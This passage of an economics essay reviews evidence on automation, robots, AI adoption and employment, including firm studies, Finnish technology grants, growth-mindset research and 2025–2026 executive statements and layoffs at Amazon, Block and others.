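Suppose five firms compete for a contract and each spends 40 hours on its bid, 200 hours in all. A new tool halves the time a bid takes. If every firm submitted the same bid as before, they would save 100 hours in total and each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning. But any firm that spends its spare 20 hours on a more elaborate bid may improve its chances, so all five do. The total returns to 200 hours, and each firm's chance of winning is still one in five. Only the client can benefit, and only if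 the more elaborate bids lead to a better choice or a better plan.

The work Parkinson described is the easier kind of waste to detect. A manager can stop circulating a weekly report for a month and see whether anyone asks for it, or charge other departments for it and see whether they pay. A manager can also check whether the extra work changes a decision. Levy retells the story of a restaurant owner named Maxwell, who ran 15 versions of a plan to renovate the restaurant and then dropped the renovation because the numbers were so poor. That was a good use of a few hours if the numbers were right. But a Texas oil and gas company lost millions of dollars on an acquisition because of errors in a spreadsheet model, so a fair assessment of the benefits must include the mistakes that easy analysis makes possible.

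None of these checks would expose the waste in the five bids. A firm that went back to simple bids would lose contracts, so its managers would correctly conclude that the elaborate ones were worth paying for. The waste appears only in the combined results of all five firms and the client. The same problem arises with bank branches, which Bessen says were opened to gain market share. A new branch may save customers a long drive or may only take them from other banks, and counts of branches and tellers don't separate the two.

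Paperwork for public projects can involve both kinds of waste. A reader's comment below Arachne's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* gives the example of the Lower Thames Crossing, a planned road tunnel east of London. By the commenter's figures, the application for permission to build it ran to 360,000 pages and cost £267 million. The commenter expects that if AI makes such documents almost free to write, applicants will produce far more pages instead of saving the money. Some of those pages might lead to a safer tunnel or less damage to the countryside. Others would be written because officials had time to ask for them, or to answer the longer objections that opponents of the road could now afford to submit.

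## What economists measured: robots, new occupations and firms that automate (1990–2024)

Spreadsheets and cash machines spread almost everywhere, which makes it hard to know what accountants and banks would have done without them. Since the 1990s, economists have had better records of robots, firms and job titles, which they have used to compare places and firms that automated heavily with similar ones that did not.

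### Tasks lost and tasks gained

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe production as a set of tasks, each of which an employer gives to a person or a machine. Moving tasks from people to machines directly reduces demand for labour, which is called the displacement effect. But automation also lowers costs, so firms sell more and customers have more money left to spend. Both increase demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over. This is the productivity effect, which Jevons and the compensation theorists relied on.

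New tasks that people do better than machines can also raise demand for labour, which is called the reinstatement effect. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced demand for corporate librarians but created work for web designers and people who help websites rank higher in search results.

The framework measures labour demand by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers:

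wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added.

Value added is a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials and other inputs from other firms. Suppose a workshop has ten tasks of equal value and people do eight of them.

| | Tasks people do | Tasks machines do | Labour's share | Value added | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 80% | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
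| Machines take over two tasks | 6 | 4 | 60% | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Value added grows by a fifth | 6 | 4 | 60% | $1,200,000 | $720,000 |
| Two new tasks for people appear | 8 | 4 | 67% | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |

Value added would have to grow by a third to restore the original wage bill without the new tasks, but only by a fifth with them. Taking on more projects of the same kind raises value added but leaves labour's share at 60 per cent, so expanding scope works through the productivity effect. It adds to reinstatement only if the extra projects need people to do new tasks.

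The productivity effect can be small even when displacement is large. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises, but people buy no more groceries and the shop creates little new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies because they are just cheap enough to replace people but save too little to create much demand elsewhere. A machine that did the same task for a tenth of the cost would displace as many people but create much more work for others.

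Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how the balance between displacement and reinstatement changed in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement in industries that adopted automation was equivalent to 17 per cent of jobs and reinstatement to 19 per cent. Between 1987 and 2016, the figures were 16 and 10 per cent. Because the later period is shorter, the annual rate of displacement rose from about 0.4 to 0.55 per cent, while that of reinstatement fell from nearly 0.5 to about 0.35 per cent. In the 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame slower productivity growth for weak employment growth since the late 1980s.

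Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these estimates from changes in each industry's labour share rather than by counting tasks. After adjusting for wages and the cost of capital, they treat a fall in the share as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. If an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same few years, the method records only the net change. The labour share can also fall without automation, as when a firm moves work abroad or gains the power to charge higher prices. The estimates are therefore better evidence that the balance between displacement and reinstatement worsened for workers than of how much machines contributed.

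### New job titles

Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller looked for new work more directly in *New Frontiers* (2024). The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on their forms, so that clerks can sort the answers into occupations. The economists compared successive editions between 1940 and 2018, and counted a title as new if it appeared for the first time and wasn't just a rewording of an old one. Wind-turbine technicians and sommeliers, for example, entered the index in 2010.

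They estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Tawil describes these as new professions, but many are specialities within old ones. The index does not record how many people hold each title, so the estimate depends on the share of titles in each occupation that are new. A new title is not necessarily an extra job, since the person who holds it might otherwise have worked under an old one.

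Autor and colleagues compared the wording of patents with descriptions of occupations to find out whether new work kept pace with automation. They classed an invention as automating if the patent resembled the tasks workers did, and as augmenting if it resembled what the occupation produced. Many occupations had plenty of both. New job titles appeared mainly in occupations with more augmenting inventions. Labour demand also grew in those occupations, while automating inventions reduced it.

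New work kept appearing after 1980, but it did less to offset automation. Automating inventions reduced labour demand more than in earlier decades, while augmenting inventions increased it no more than before. Many of the new jobs before 1980 were in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then most have been in well-paid professions, with a smaller group in low-paid services. These results match Acemoglu and Restrepo's on timing, and they deserve some weight because they come from patents and job titles instead of labour shares.

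### Robots in the United States and Europe

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that can weld, paint or move parts without an operator. In Europe, the number of robots per 1,000 workers rose by 140 per cent between 2000 and 2019, according to *The Impact of ICT and Robots on Labour Market* (2022). Robots are useful for research because manufacturers report how many they sell to each industry, and because they are usually meant to do work that people used to do.

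In *Robots and Jobs*, published in 2020, Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure to robots from its initial mix of industries and how fast those industries adopted them. A zone with many car factories was highly exposed. They used adoption rates from the same industries in five European countries, because American carmakers might have bought robots in response to some other problem that was also reducing employment.

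For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points compared with less exposed zones, and wages fell by 0.77 per cent. These comparisons overstate the national loss, because jobs disappear near a car plant that installs robots, while people everywhere can buy its cheaper cars. Allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work nationally by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42 per cent. The United States added roughly one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, which implies about 400,000 fewer jobs, or 0.3 per cent of employment.

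In *Robots at Work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that growing use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour and lowered prices. Total hours worked did not fall detectably, although low-skilled workers' share of them fell.

The German results are in between. Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner used social security records to follow workers and local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. Each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but service businesses in the same areas added enough jobs to offset the loss. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a different role. The losses fell on young people because factories stopped hiring them. By contrast, when American telephone exchanges converted to dial, the existing operators suffered most and young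 women found other work.

The studies disagree partly because some compare places and others compare industries. If a car plant sheds workers and they stop eating at a local diner, the diner's losses count in a comparison of places but not in a comparison of industries. Countries also differ. German unions and works councils, which represent employees within a firm, have often accepted slower wage growth in return for secure jobs. German manufacturers also export heavily, so some of the jobs their robots eliminated may have been at competitors abroad.

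Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic did a meta-analysis of 33 studies of robots and employment. They found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish results showing negative effects on employment, and after correcting for this the average effect was close to zero. That makes mass unemployment from this generation of robots unlikely, but an average near zero can still include serious losses in places like the American car towns.

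### Firms that automate and their rivals

Firms that buy robots usually grow. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka used a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20 to 25 per cent more than similar firms without them and employed about ten per cent more people. Output grew much faster than employment, so the robots saved labour, but the firms expanded enough to need more workers.

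Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found much the same in France. Only 598 of the 55,390 manufacturers they studied adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed a fifth of the workers. Their value added grew by about 20 per cent more than that of other firms, and their employment by about 11 per cent more.

Some of that growth was business stealing, as with the tax preparer whose new tool drew clients away from nine others. In the French study, when the share of a firm's competitors using robots rose by ten percentage points, the firm's own employment fell by about 2.5 per cent. Across adopters and competitors together, a 20-point rise in robot adoption was associated with a fall of about 3.2 per cent in industry employment. Sales moved to firms that needed fewer workers, and total sales did not grow enough to offset the job losses. Firms without robots also lost jobs in Spain.

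Business stealing can also make the benefits of automation look larger than they are in a firm-level study. If a firm with robots gains 10 jobs while its rival loses 10, a comparison of the two shows a difference of 20 jobs, although total employment has not changed.

Aghion, Antonin, Bunel and Jaravel reached a more favourable conclusion about France, using records from 1994 to 2015 and a measure of automation that covered many kinds of industrial machinery. A ten per cent increase in automation raised employment by about 2.8 per cent and sales by 3.7 per cent, and lowered prices by half a per cent. They found that employment rose in whole industries as well as in single firms, but only in industries that faced foreign competition. Some of the extra French jobs may therefore have come at the expense of workers in other countries, whom French records do not cover. The other French team studied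 robots, which usually take over tasks from people, whereas some of the machinery in this study, such as a new furnace or press, may simply let a factory make more.

### Why Finnish manufacturers bought machines

These employment figures don't show whether firms were trying to do more or to do the same work with fewer people. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) has unusually good evidence on this question because Finnish manufacturers had to explain their plans in order to get money.

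Between 1994 and 2018, a programme funded by the European Union and the Finnish government helped small and medium-sized firms buy new technology. A typical grant was €80,000 and paid for 15 to 35 per cent of the cost. Most of the money went on physical equipment such as robots, laser cutters and computer-controlled machine tools. The firms had an average of 17 employees, mainly machinists, welders and machine operators.

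Hirvonen and colleagues compared firms that won a grant with firms that applied but did not win, from five years before applying to five years after. To compare firms with similar chances of winning, the researchers trained a program to estimate those chances from the wording of officials' reports on the applications. Investment, employment and skills had followed similar paths in both groups before they applied.

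Winners then spent about €100,000 more on machinery than losers. Over five years the winners' employment rose by 23 per cent and their revenue by about 30 per cent. Revenue per worker, the share of revenue paid in wages and the average education of the workforce did not change detectably. The Finnish firms grew without becoming noticeably more efficient, whereas in the Spanish study robots reduced the labour needed for each unit of output.

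Hirvonen and colleagues read the applications and recorded the reasons each firm gave for its investment. Many firms gave several.

| Reason in the application | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Expansion, such as growth or more capacity | 73.9% |
| Productivity | 51.6% |
| New products | 31.1% |
| Better quality | 29.9% |
| New capabilities or flexibility | 29.4% |
| Response to changes in the market | 26.0% |
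| Labour costs or labour productivity | 13.9% |

Only 4.7 per cent mentioned labour without also planning to change what they made. But because one of the programme's aims is to create jobs, applicants had good reason to talk about growth. Hirvonen and colleagues therefore checked the applications against a confidential EU survey that 708 of the firms had answered. Saving labour was a more common aim in the survey than in the applications, but still a minority one. In the survey, 20.6 per cent of firms rated lower labour costs as a highly important reason for innovating, compared with 43.4 per cent for solutions for particular customers.

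One of the firms made pistons for industrial engines and had bought a robotic arm, a machine tool and design software. The robot automated some tasks, but the chief executive gave a different reason for the purchase: "With the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons." Cutting the price of its existing pistons would not have increased sales much, because a piston is a small part of the cost of an engine. The same was true of the dockyard washers that Schloss wrote about. The firm grew by making larger, lighter pistons that it could not make before.

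Other winners also changed what they exported, introducing and dropping products more often than losers did and adding 0.15 exported products to an average of 1.55. Hirvonen and colleagues found that prices rose by about 30 per cent where they could measure them, though the estimate from one of their two sources was too imprecise to rule out no change. In Bessen's account of cotton, cheaper cloth created demand. These firms seem to have found demand by offering something better or more specialised, so elasticities estimated from past price cuts would not have predicted their growth.

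The managers also said they had not automated more because automating a worker's tasks has a high fixed cost, which firms recover only over long production runs, and their firms made small batches of products that kept changing. One company could have automated its assembly work but would have had to commit to particular models and parts. Another used robots during peaks in demand because it could not hire skilled workers for short periods. Hirvonen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to mass producers of goods such as steel or cement, which compete mainly on cost.

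The comparison between winners and losers is credible but imperfect. Only about 15 per cent of applicants were rejected, and they tended to be smaller firms that had asked for less money. When Hirvonen and colleagues compared winners with similar firms that had never applied, employment still rose by 21.7 per cent, according to their slides for *What Do Technology Grants Do?* (2025). Losers also bought machinery, so the study measures the effect of investing somewhat more. It also cannot show how many jobs the winners' competitors lost. Winners rarely hired from the losing firms, but many of their competitors were probably abroad.

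The study's conclusions narrowed during revision. An earlier version, *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), described the results as effects of advanced technologies and reported that 91 per cent of firms had invested for new products, changing demand or similar reasons. The 2025 version is about the effects of subsidies and separates those reasons, so new products now account for only 31.1 per cent. The employment estimate stayed at 23 per cent. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has conditionally accepted the paper, according to *Tutkijaesittely Aapo Stenhammar* (2026), Labore's profile of one of the researchers.

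### AI specialists and new products

Large American companies that invested in AI during the 2010s also grew by adding products. The AI of that period mostly used data to predict things such as which customers would default or which molecules were worth testing, and it did not write reports or code.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, had no direct record of companies' spending on AI, so they counted the employees who worked on AI. They used job advertisements to learn which skills went with machine learning and related fields, then looked for those skills in a database of employment histories covering 535 million people. Their main sample was 1,052 publicly listed companies outside the technology sector, from 2010 to 2018.

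They compared companies by how much the AI share of their workforce had grown. A company one standard deviation above average (well above, but not exceptional) had 19.5 per cent more growth in sales and 18.1 per cent more in employment over the eight years. The growth began two to three years after the investment. Companies that invested heavily in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand.

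A company might still have hired AI specialists because it already planned to expand. Babina and colleagues therefore used some firms' long-standing recruiting links with universities that happened to be strong in AI research. Those links dated from before 2010, when few companies outside the technology industry were looking for AI specialists, but they later made such specialists easier to hire. Growth traceable to these links was larger, at 32 per cent for sales and 33 per cent for employment, though the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference from the first set.

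The same increase in AI staff went with 13 per cent more trademarks and about 23 per cent more product patents. Companies register a trademark when a product is ready to sell, so trademarks reflect finished projects more than attempted ones. The trademark result only just reached statistical significance. A third measure, based on how companies described their products in annual reports, did not hold up once Babina and colleagues adjusted for differences between firms. The evidence that AI widened the range of products is fairly good for patents and weaker for what companies sold.

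Babina and colleagues found no sign that AI reduced costs. Operating expenses grew about as fast as sales, sales per worker did not change, and companies did not patent more production processes. They suggest that AI helped firms decide which products were worth developing, and so made experiments cheaper. They mention Moderna, which used AI in developing its COVID-19 vaccine in 65 days. They caution that hiring AI specialists alone would not have produced this growth, since developing a new product takes other staff and capital.

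This study also partly tests for business stealing. If companies using AI had only taken sales from competitors in the same industry, the industry would not have grown. But among listed companies, industries that invested more in AI had 17 per cent more growth in sales and 20 per cent more in employment. The gains were smaller in census data that included private companies. The test cannot detect sales taken from a different industry, and industries growing for other reasons may have hired more AI specialists.

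The benefits went mainly to large companies. The smallest third of firms in each industry gained nothing detectable from AI, and the largest firm's share of sales rose in industries that invested more in it. Babina and colleagues think this is because large companies had more data to train AI systems on.

Later work supports the link between AI and new products but differs on some details. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, identified when companies installed AI products and found that these companies then patented more than companies that had not installed them. The effect was not concentrated among large firms, perhaps because installing a finished AI product requires less data than building one. Morse and Nain (2026) found that companies whose inventions drew on AI increased employment, mainly because their output grew. They attribute this growth to better production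 processes as well as new products, whereas Babina and colleagues had found no increase in process patents.

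## Growth mindset in psychology and in business: from Dweck to the AI layoffs (2006–2026)

Companies that hired AI specialists in the 2010s tended to grow. In 2025 and 2026, with far more capable AI, some executives announced layoffs, while others promised to keep their staff and do more. Jensen Huang attributed the difference to imagination, which would make it a matter of what managers believe. Psychologists have long studied beliefs that sound similar, but Carol Dweck, who popularised the terms "growth mindset" and "fixed mindset" in her book *Mindset* (2006), used them for beliefs about whether people can develop their own abilities.

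### Beliefs about ability

Dweck's two mindsets are beliefs about whether ability can change. Dweck argued that people who think ability is fixed avoid hard tasks for fear of looking stupid, while people who think it can grow seek them out and recover better from failure.

This theory is about ability, not the amount of work. A manager may believe that every accounts clerk could learn to program, yet expect the department never to have more than 8,000 invoices a month to process. Another manager may think talent is inborn and still see a hundred projects worth starting.

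Dweck applied the theory to business in the same book, and managers took it to mean that they should train people, let them try unfamiliar work and tolerate some failure. Satya Nadella made growth mindset part of Microsoft's culture after becoming chief executive in 2014. Microsoft still cut more than 15,000 jobs in 2025, about seven per cent of its workforce, according to Moneywise's *Jensen Huang calls out CEOs laying off workers*. Nadella could believe without contradiction that employees can learn and that Microsoft needs fewer of them.

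Psychologists have tested the theory mostly in schools, by teaching some students that ability can grow and comparing their later results with other students'. They report the difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely results are spread. An effect of 0.1 means the average student who had the lesson did better than about 54 per cent of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the lesson had no effect.

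Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, pooled 63 studies of almost 98,000 students. Burnette, Billingsley and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions*, pooled 53 samples and separately analysed the students researchers expected to benefit most, such as those with low grades. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* gives their figure for the other students. Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019), in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*, ran a trial in a nationally representative sample of American public schools.

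| Source | Students | Effect on achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | All 63 studies | 0.05 |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | Six best-designed studies | 0.02 |
| Burnette and colleagues | Groups expected to benefit most | 0.14 |
| Burnette and colleagues | Other students | 0.04 |
| Yeager and colleagues | Lower-achieving students | 0.11 |

Both reviews find little or no benefit for the average student. Macnamara and Burgoyne think even the 0.05 effect they found probably comes from flawed studies, because it lost statistical significance when they corrected for unpublished results. They also found that researchers with a financial interest in the lessons reported larger effects. Dweck and other researchers had founded a company that sells such lessons to schools.

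The national trial is the best evidence that the lessons can help some students. Students spent less than an hour online learning that the brain grows stronger with use, like a muscle. Among 6,320 lower-achieving students, average grades rose by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, and the share with an average below 2.0 fell from an estimated 46 to 41 per cent, based on the trial's model. Dweck was one of the researchers, but the team had published its analysis plan in advance and an outside firm collected the data. Grades rose more in schools where other students chose difficult work.

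Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, argue that reviewers should ask where growth mindset lessons work instead of whether they work. Several of these researchers had also worked on the national trial. Burnette and colleagues expect the effects of future lessons on achievement to range from −0.08 to 0.35 among the students most likely to benefit, so a school cannot assume its own lessons will help.

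### Seeing the job as changeable

*Getting Unstuck* (Berg, Wrzesniewski and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study to the question of what people do at work. The researchers tested a "dual-growth mindset", in which employees see both themselves and the design of their jobs as changeable. They ran one experiment at a large technology company, without fully random assignment, and a controlled one with employees from many organisations and occupations.

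Berg and colleagues found that employees encouraged to see both themselves and their jobs as changeable became happier, by their own and observers' accounts, and that the gain lasted at least six months. Encouraging only one of the two beliefs had no lasting effect. They also found signs that people with both beliefs planned bigger changes to their jobs, such as to which tasks they did and how they did them.

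The study supports the idea that beliefs about work, not only about ability, can affect what employees do. But Berg and colleagues measured happiness, not output, the number of projects or employment. Swapping a dull task for a more interesting one may make an employee much happier without the employer attempting anything new. The participants were also redesigning their own jobs, whereas a chief executive decides how many jobs there will be.

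### Executives who promised to do more

In July 2025 Huang told CNN that productivity gains would lead to job losses "if the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*). He argued that productivity and employment had risen together for 300 years because people kept thinking of better things to build. At Nvidia's 2026 conference he said that other executives who responded to AI by cutting staff were "out of imagination", and that companies with imagination would "do more with more".

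The 2026 claim is harder to defend, because a company can have few ideas that its customers would pay for even if the world is full of ideas. Huang has a better case in radiology, where hospitals have a backlog of patients. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. The number of practising radiologists in the United States grew by about 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, according to a study cited in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Reading scans is only part of the job, and Huang expects hospitals that can read them faster to treat more people and hire more staff. Hinton's forecast was wrong, but the figures don't show that AI created any of the jobs, because most of those years came before AI was widely used in radiology and growth of one per cent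 a year is not much faster than the population's.

Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, made the same complaint about imagination in May 2026. He told Wired that if engineers became three or four times more productive, Google would want to do "three or four times more stuff" (PC Gamer quotes the interview). A year earlier, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had said he would keep adding engineers at least into 2026, though this commitment did not cover the rest of the workforce. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet CEO Expects to Keep Hiring Engineers as AI Advances* (2025) notes that Google had made several rounds of layoffs in recent years.

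Aaron Levie's December 2025 essay, *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, explains why small companies might respond most to AI. A large company can move people to a new project, whereas a small one has to choose between a better website, a new product and answering its customers. Levie describes a ten-person firm that has never had its own software because building and maintaining it would take several people. With AI, one employee can make a prototype in a few days and find out whether it is useful. Levie expects people to keep their jobs because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, still need someone to manage them and combine their work. His company, Box, was adopting AI throughout its operations without cutting jobs, according to Every's *How Box Is Building an AI-first Company* (2025).

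Landymore's *CEOs Say AI Gives Them Only Two Options* quotes Gustav Söderström, co-chief executive of Spotify, telling investors in 2026 that a company could use AI to save money by cutting staff, or keep about the same number of people and "do more". Spotify was keeping its headcount roughly flat and releasing more, which is scope expansion but creates no new jobs at the company.

All these executives have something to gain from optimism about AI. Nvidia sells the chips, Google sells AI services and Box sells document software with AI agents built in. Hassabis also needed to retain engineers, since Google was losing leading AI staff to Anthropic and OpenAI (ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*). Companies that cut staff buy Nvidia's chips too, so a public backlash against AI would hurt Nvidia more than layoffs would. Huang has said that executives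 who blame layoffs on AI are "scaring people".

### Amazon: more projects and fewer people

Much of the June 2025 memo by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, resembles Huang's view, although Jassy is often cited as an example of the opposite one. Jassy wrote that AI agents would change "the scope and speed" of what Amazon could do for customers. Amazon had more than 1,000 AI services and applications built or in progress, which he called a small fraction of what it would eventually build. He also predicted that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, and that its corporate workforce would shrink over the next few years.

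Jassy has a growth mindset about work by any reasonable reading, but he still expected Amazon to employ fewer people. His forecast resembles the example of the firm that went from 10 projects to 15 and needed a quarter fewer hours. He also asked employees to learn about AI and experiment with it, which is close to Dweck's advice. The memo was also good publicity, since it described the AI products that Amazon sells to shoppers, advertisers and other companies.

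Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, citing AI and automation, according to Moneywise. In July it cut jobs in the division that builds its own large AI models. A spokesperson said Amazon was concentrating on the projects that mattered most (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). In October it cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs, mainly in its stores division (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). In December it again cut fewer than 1,000, in teams including Kindle and human resources (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*).

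This time Amazon denied that AI was the cause, as Grace L. reported in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (2026). The layoffs are consistent with Jassy's forecast, but they do not measure the net change in Amazon's workforce, because a company can hire in one division while cutting jobs in another.

### Block: a large cut and then another

Jack Dorsey made a much deeper cut at Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App. In February 2026 he announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000, and told shareholders that AI had changed "what it means to build and run a company". The shares rose more than 20 per cent before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach (2026)). Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, according to Fortune (2026).

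Jack Dorsey said Block's business was strong and that one large cut would damage morale and trust less than repeated small ones. In April he added that acting early let Block treat people more generously, including those who stayed (Fortune (2026)). The history in Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* makes the February decision look less sudden.

| Date | Staffing at Block |
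|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 13,000 employees; Dorsey says hiring has outpaced the business |
| January 2024 | About 1,000 jobs cut |
| March 2025 | 931 jobs cut |
| February 2026 | More than 4,000 jobs cut |
| November 2026 | More jobs cut, number not disclosed |

The November cuts went against Dorsey's argument for making cuts in a single round, and the terms were less generous. Employees laid off in February got six months of health cover, while those laid off in November were offered three months of premiums.

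Block did keep starting new projects. In August Dorsey said the company was developing and releasing products faster with little more than half its former staff (Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). By November it had introduced a self-service ordering machine for restaurants, a voice model and Builderlab, a platform that sells Block's internal AI tools to other companies. Dorsey now earns money if other executives copy his way of working, so his advice to them deserves the same caution as Huang's.

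The financial results are good but provide little evidence of whether 6,000 people can do the work of 10,000. Gross profit in the third quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, while spending on product development fell by 11 per cent, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost all of the rise in adjusted operating income to Cash App's lending. Consumer loans grew by 40 per cent to $19 billion. A company with capital and willing borrowers can expand its lending quickly whatever the size of its engineering teams, and losses on the loans may not appear until later.

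Dorsey's target was gross profit of more than $2 million per employee, compared with about $500,000 between 2019 and 2024 (The Decoder). Block forecasts gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026, or about $2.1 million for each of 6,000 employees. With 10,000 employees, it would need $20 billion to meet the target. If gross profit kept growing by 22 per cent a year, Block could have reached $20 billion a little over two years later by not hiring. Dorsey instead cut staff to meet the target at once, although the business was growing.

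### Other reasons for layoffs

Tangermann's *Nvidia CEO Begs Execs to Stop Telling Workers They’re Fired* reports that former employees blamed the cuts at Block on over-hiring, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Decoder also points to duplicate teams and a headcount limit that Dorsey had set before the push into AI. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 because its share price lagged.

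If Block employed too many people in 2023, its managers had overestimated how much worthwhile work there was. In that case, some of the later layoffs corrected a mistake made by people with too much of a growth mindset, the opposite of the fault Huang criticised.

Some months after the remark about imagination, Huang asked how AI could have caused layoffs two years earlier if it had only become useful in the past six months. This is a fair objection to claims about the 2024 layoffs, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier explanation. If AI had not yet made staff more productive, those layoffs cannot show that executives lacked ideas for using the extra time. The objection is weaker against Block's cuts in February 2026, when AI could already do much more.

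Some executives may cut staff to pay for AI. Moneywise reports that Meta was preparing to cut about 15,000 jobs while doubling its AI budget to $135 billion. Even if each job cost $400,000 a year, the cuts would save only $6 billion a year, about nine per cent of the increase. Layoffs on that scale could reassure investors about the spending but could not pay for most of it.

Public explanations are poor evidence of AI's role in layoffs. An executive who credits AI can present a cut as progress instead of a correction, and Block's share price shows how investors may respond. An executive who fears angering employees or politicians has reason to deny that AI was involved. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, was unusually frank when she told investors that the company did not know what its best size would be.

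### When cutting is the right reading

Huang is right about managers who never ask what else their people could do. Suppose the firm with ten projects halves the hours each one takes, saving $500,000 a year, and its managers lay off half the staff without looking at the projects they had turned down. If ten of those would each bring in $75,000 a year and now cost $50,000, the firm gives up $250,000 a year in profit.

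But if the managers look and find nothing worth doing, keeping everyone costs $500,000 a year. In this example, missing ten good projects would cost the firm no more than that. A project that was not worth doing at $100,000 can bring in at most $100,000, so doing it for $50,000 gains the firm at most $50,000, which is also the cost of leaving the project's hours idle. This assumes the managers had already found every project worth more than $100,000. Layoffs also cost money. Block's February restructuring cost $495 million and should save $800 million to $900 million a year, so it should pay for itself in about seven months.

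Limited demand is easiest to see in work that comes in a set quantity. Block's November cuts included jobs in customer operations and risk operations, and the company mentioned better tools for routine tasks in its notice to staff. The number of active Cash App accounts had grown by four per cent in a year. If each account generates the same number of queries and a tool halves the time each query takes, the hours needed fall by 48 per cent. Managers could use some of that time to answer customers faster or more thoroughly, but they can't increase the number of queries.

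Capital explains some of the differences between companies. Alphabet planned to invest $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, and supply shortages limited it more than money did (The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*). Hassabis could promise to do three or four times as much because Google could pay for the computers, testing and marketing for the extra projects. A small software firm with the same ideas and a bank loan due might have to use the productivity gains from AI to cut costs instead. But lack of capital doesn't explain the job cuts at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta well, since all three were spending heavily on AI.

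### Separating belief from circumstance

Comparing Huang with Dorsey cannot show how much mindset matters, because Nvidia and Block differ in almost everything else. Researchers would need to record what managers believed before they had the tool. They could ask managers to list the projects they had turned down, with estimates of cost and value, and then compare firms with similar customers, finances and past hiring. If firms whose managers gave longer lists later kept more staff than similar firms, belief would explain some of the difference. The Finnish grant applications are a partial model, since they recorded firms' reasons before most of the investment.

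Comparing layoffs across departments within one company would also help. Layoffs driven by a chief executive's outlook should affect product development as well as customer support, while layoffs driven by circumstances should be concentrated where the amount of work is fixed. Block's November cuts fit the second pattern, but Amazon's cuts to its AI division do not, because there was still plenty of demand for better AI models. Another useful test would be a change of chief executive while demand and technology stayed much the same.

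The most direct test would be a trial like the one Yeager and colleagues ran in schools. Researchers could ask managers at randomly chosen firms to list and value their postponed projects before deciding how many people to employ, and leave managers at other firms to decide as usual. A difference in staffing between the two groups would show that considering possible work affects managers' decisions. The researchers would need to follow the extra projects for several years, because managers who have just written a long list may hire too many people.

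## Whether AI has widened the range of projects (2025–2026)

By 2026 economists could compare executives' predictions about AI with records of what people had produced. The best records come from software, because programmers adopted AI early and the websites where they share code log each stage of their work. Programmers save changes in small batches called commits. They submit finished work as a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review it and add it to the project. Developers keep each project's code in a repository and publish finished versions as releases.

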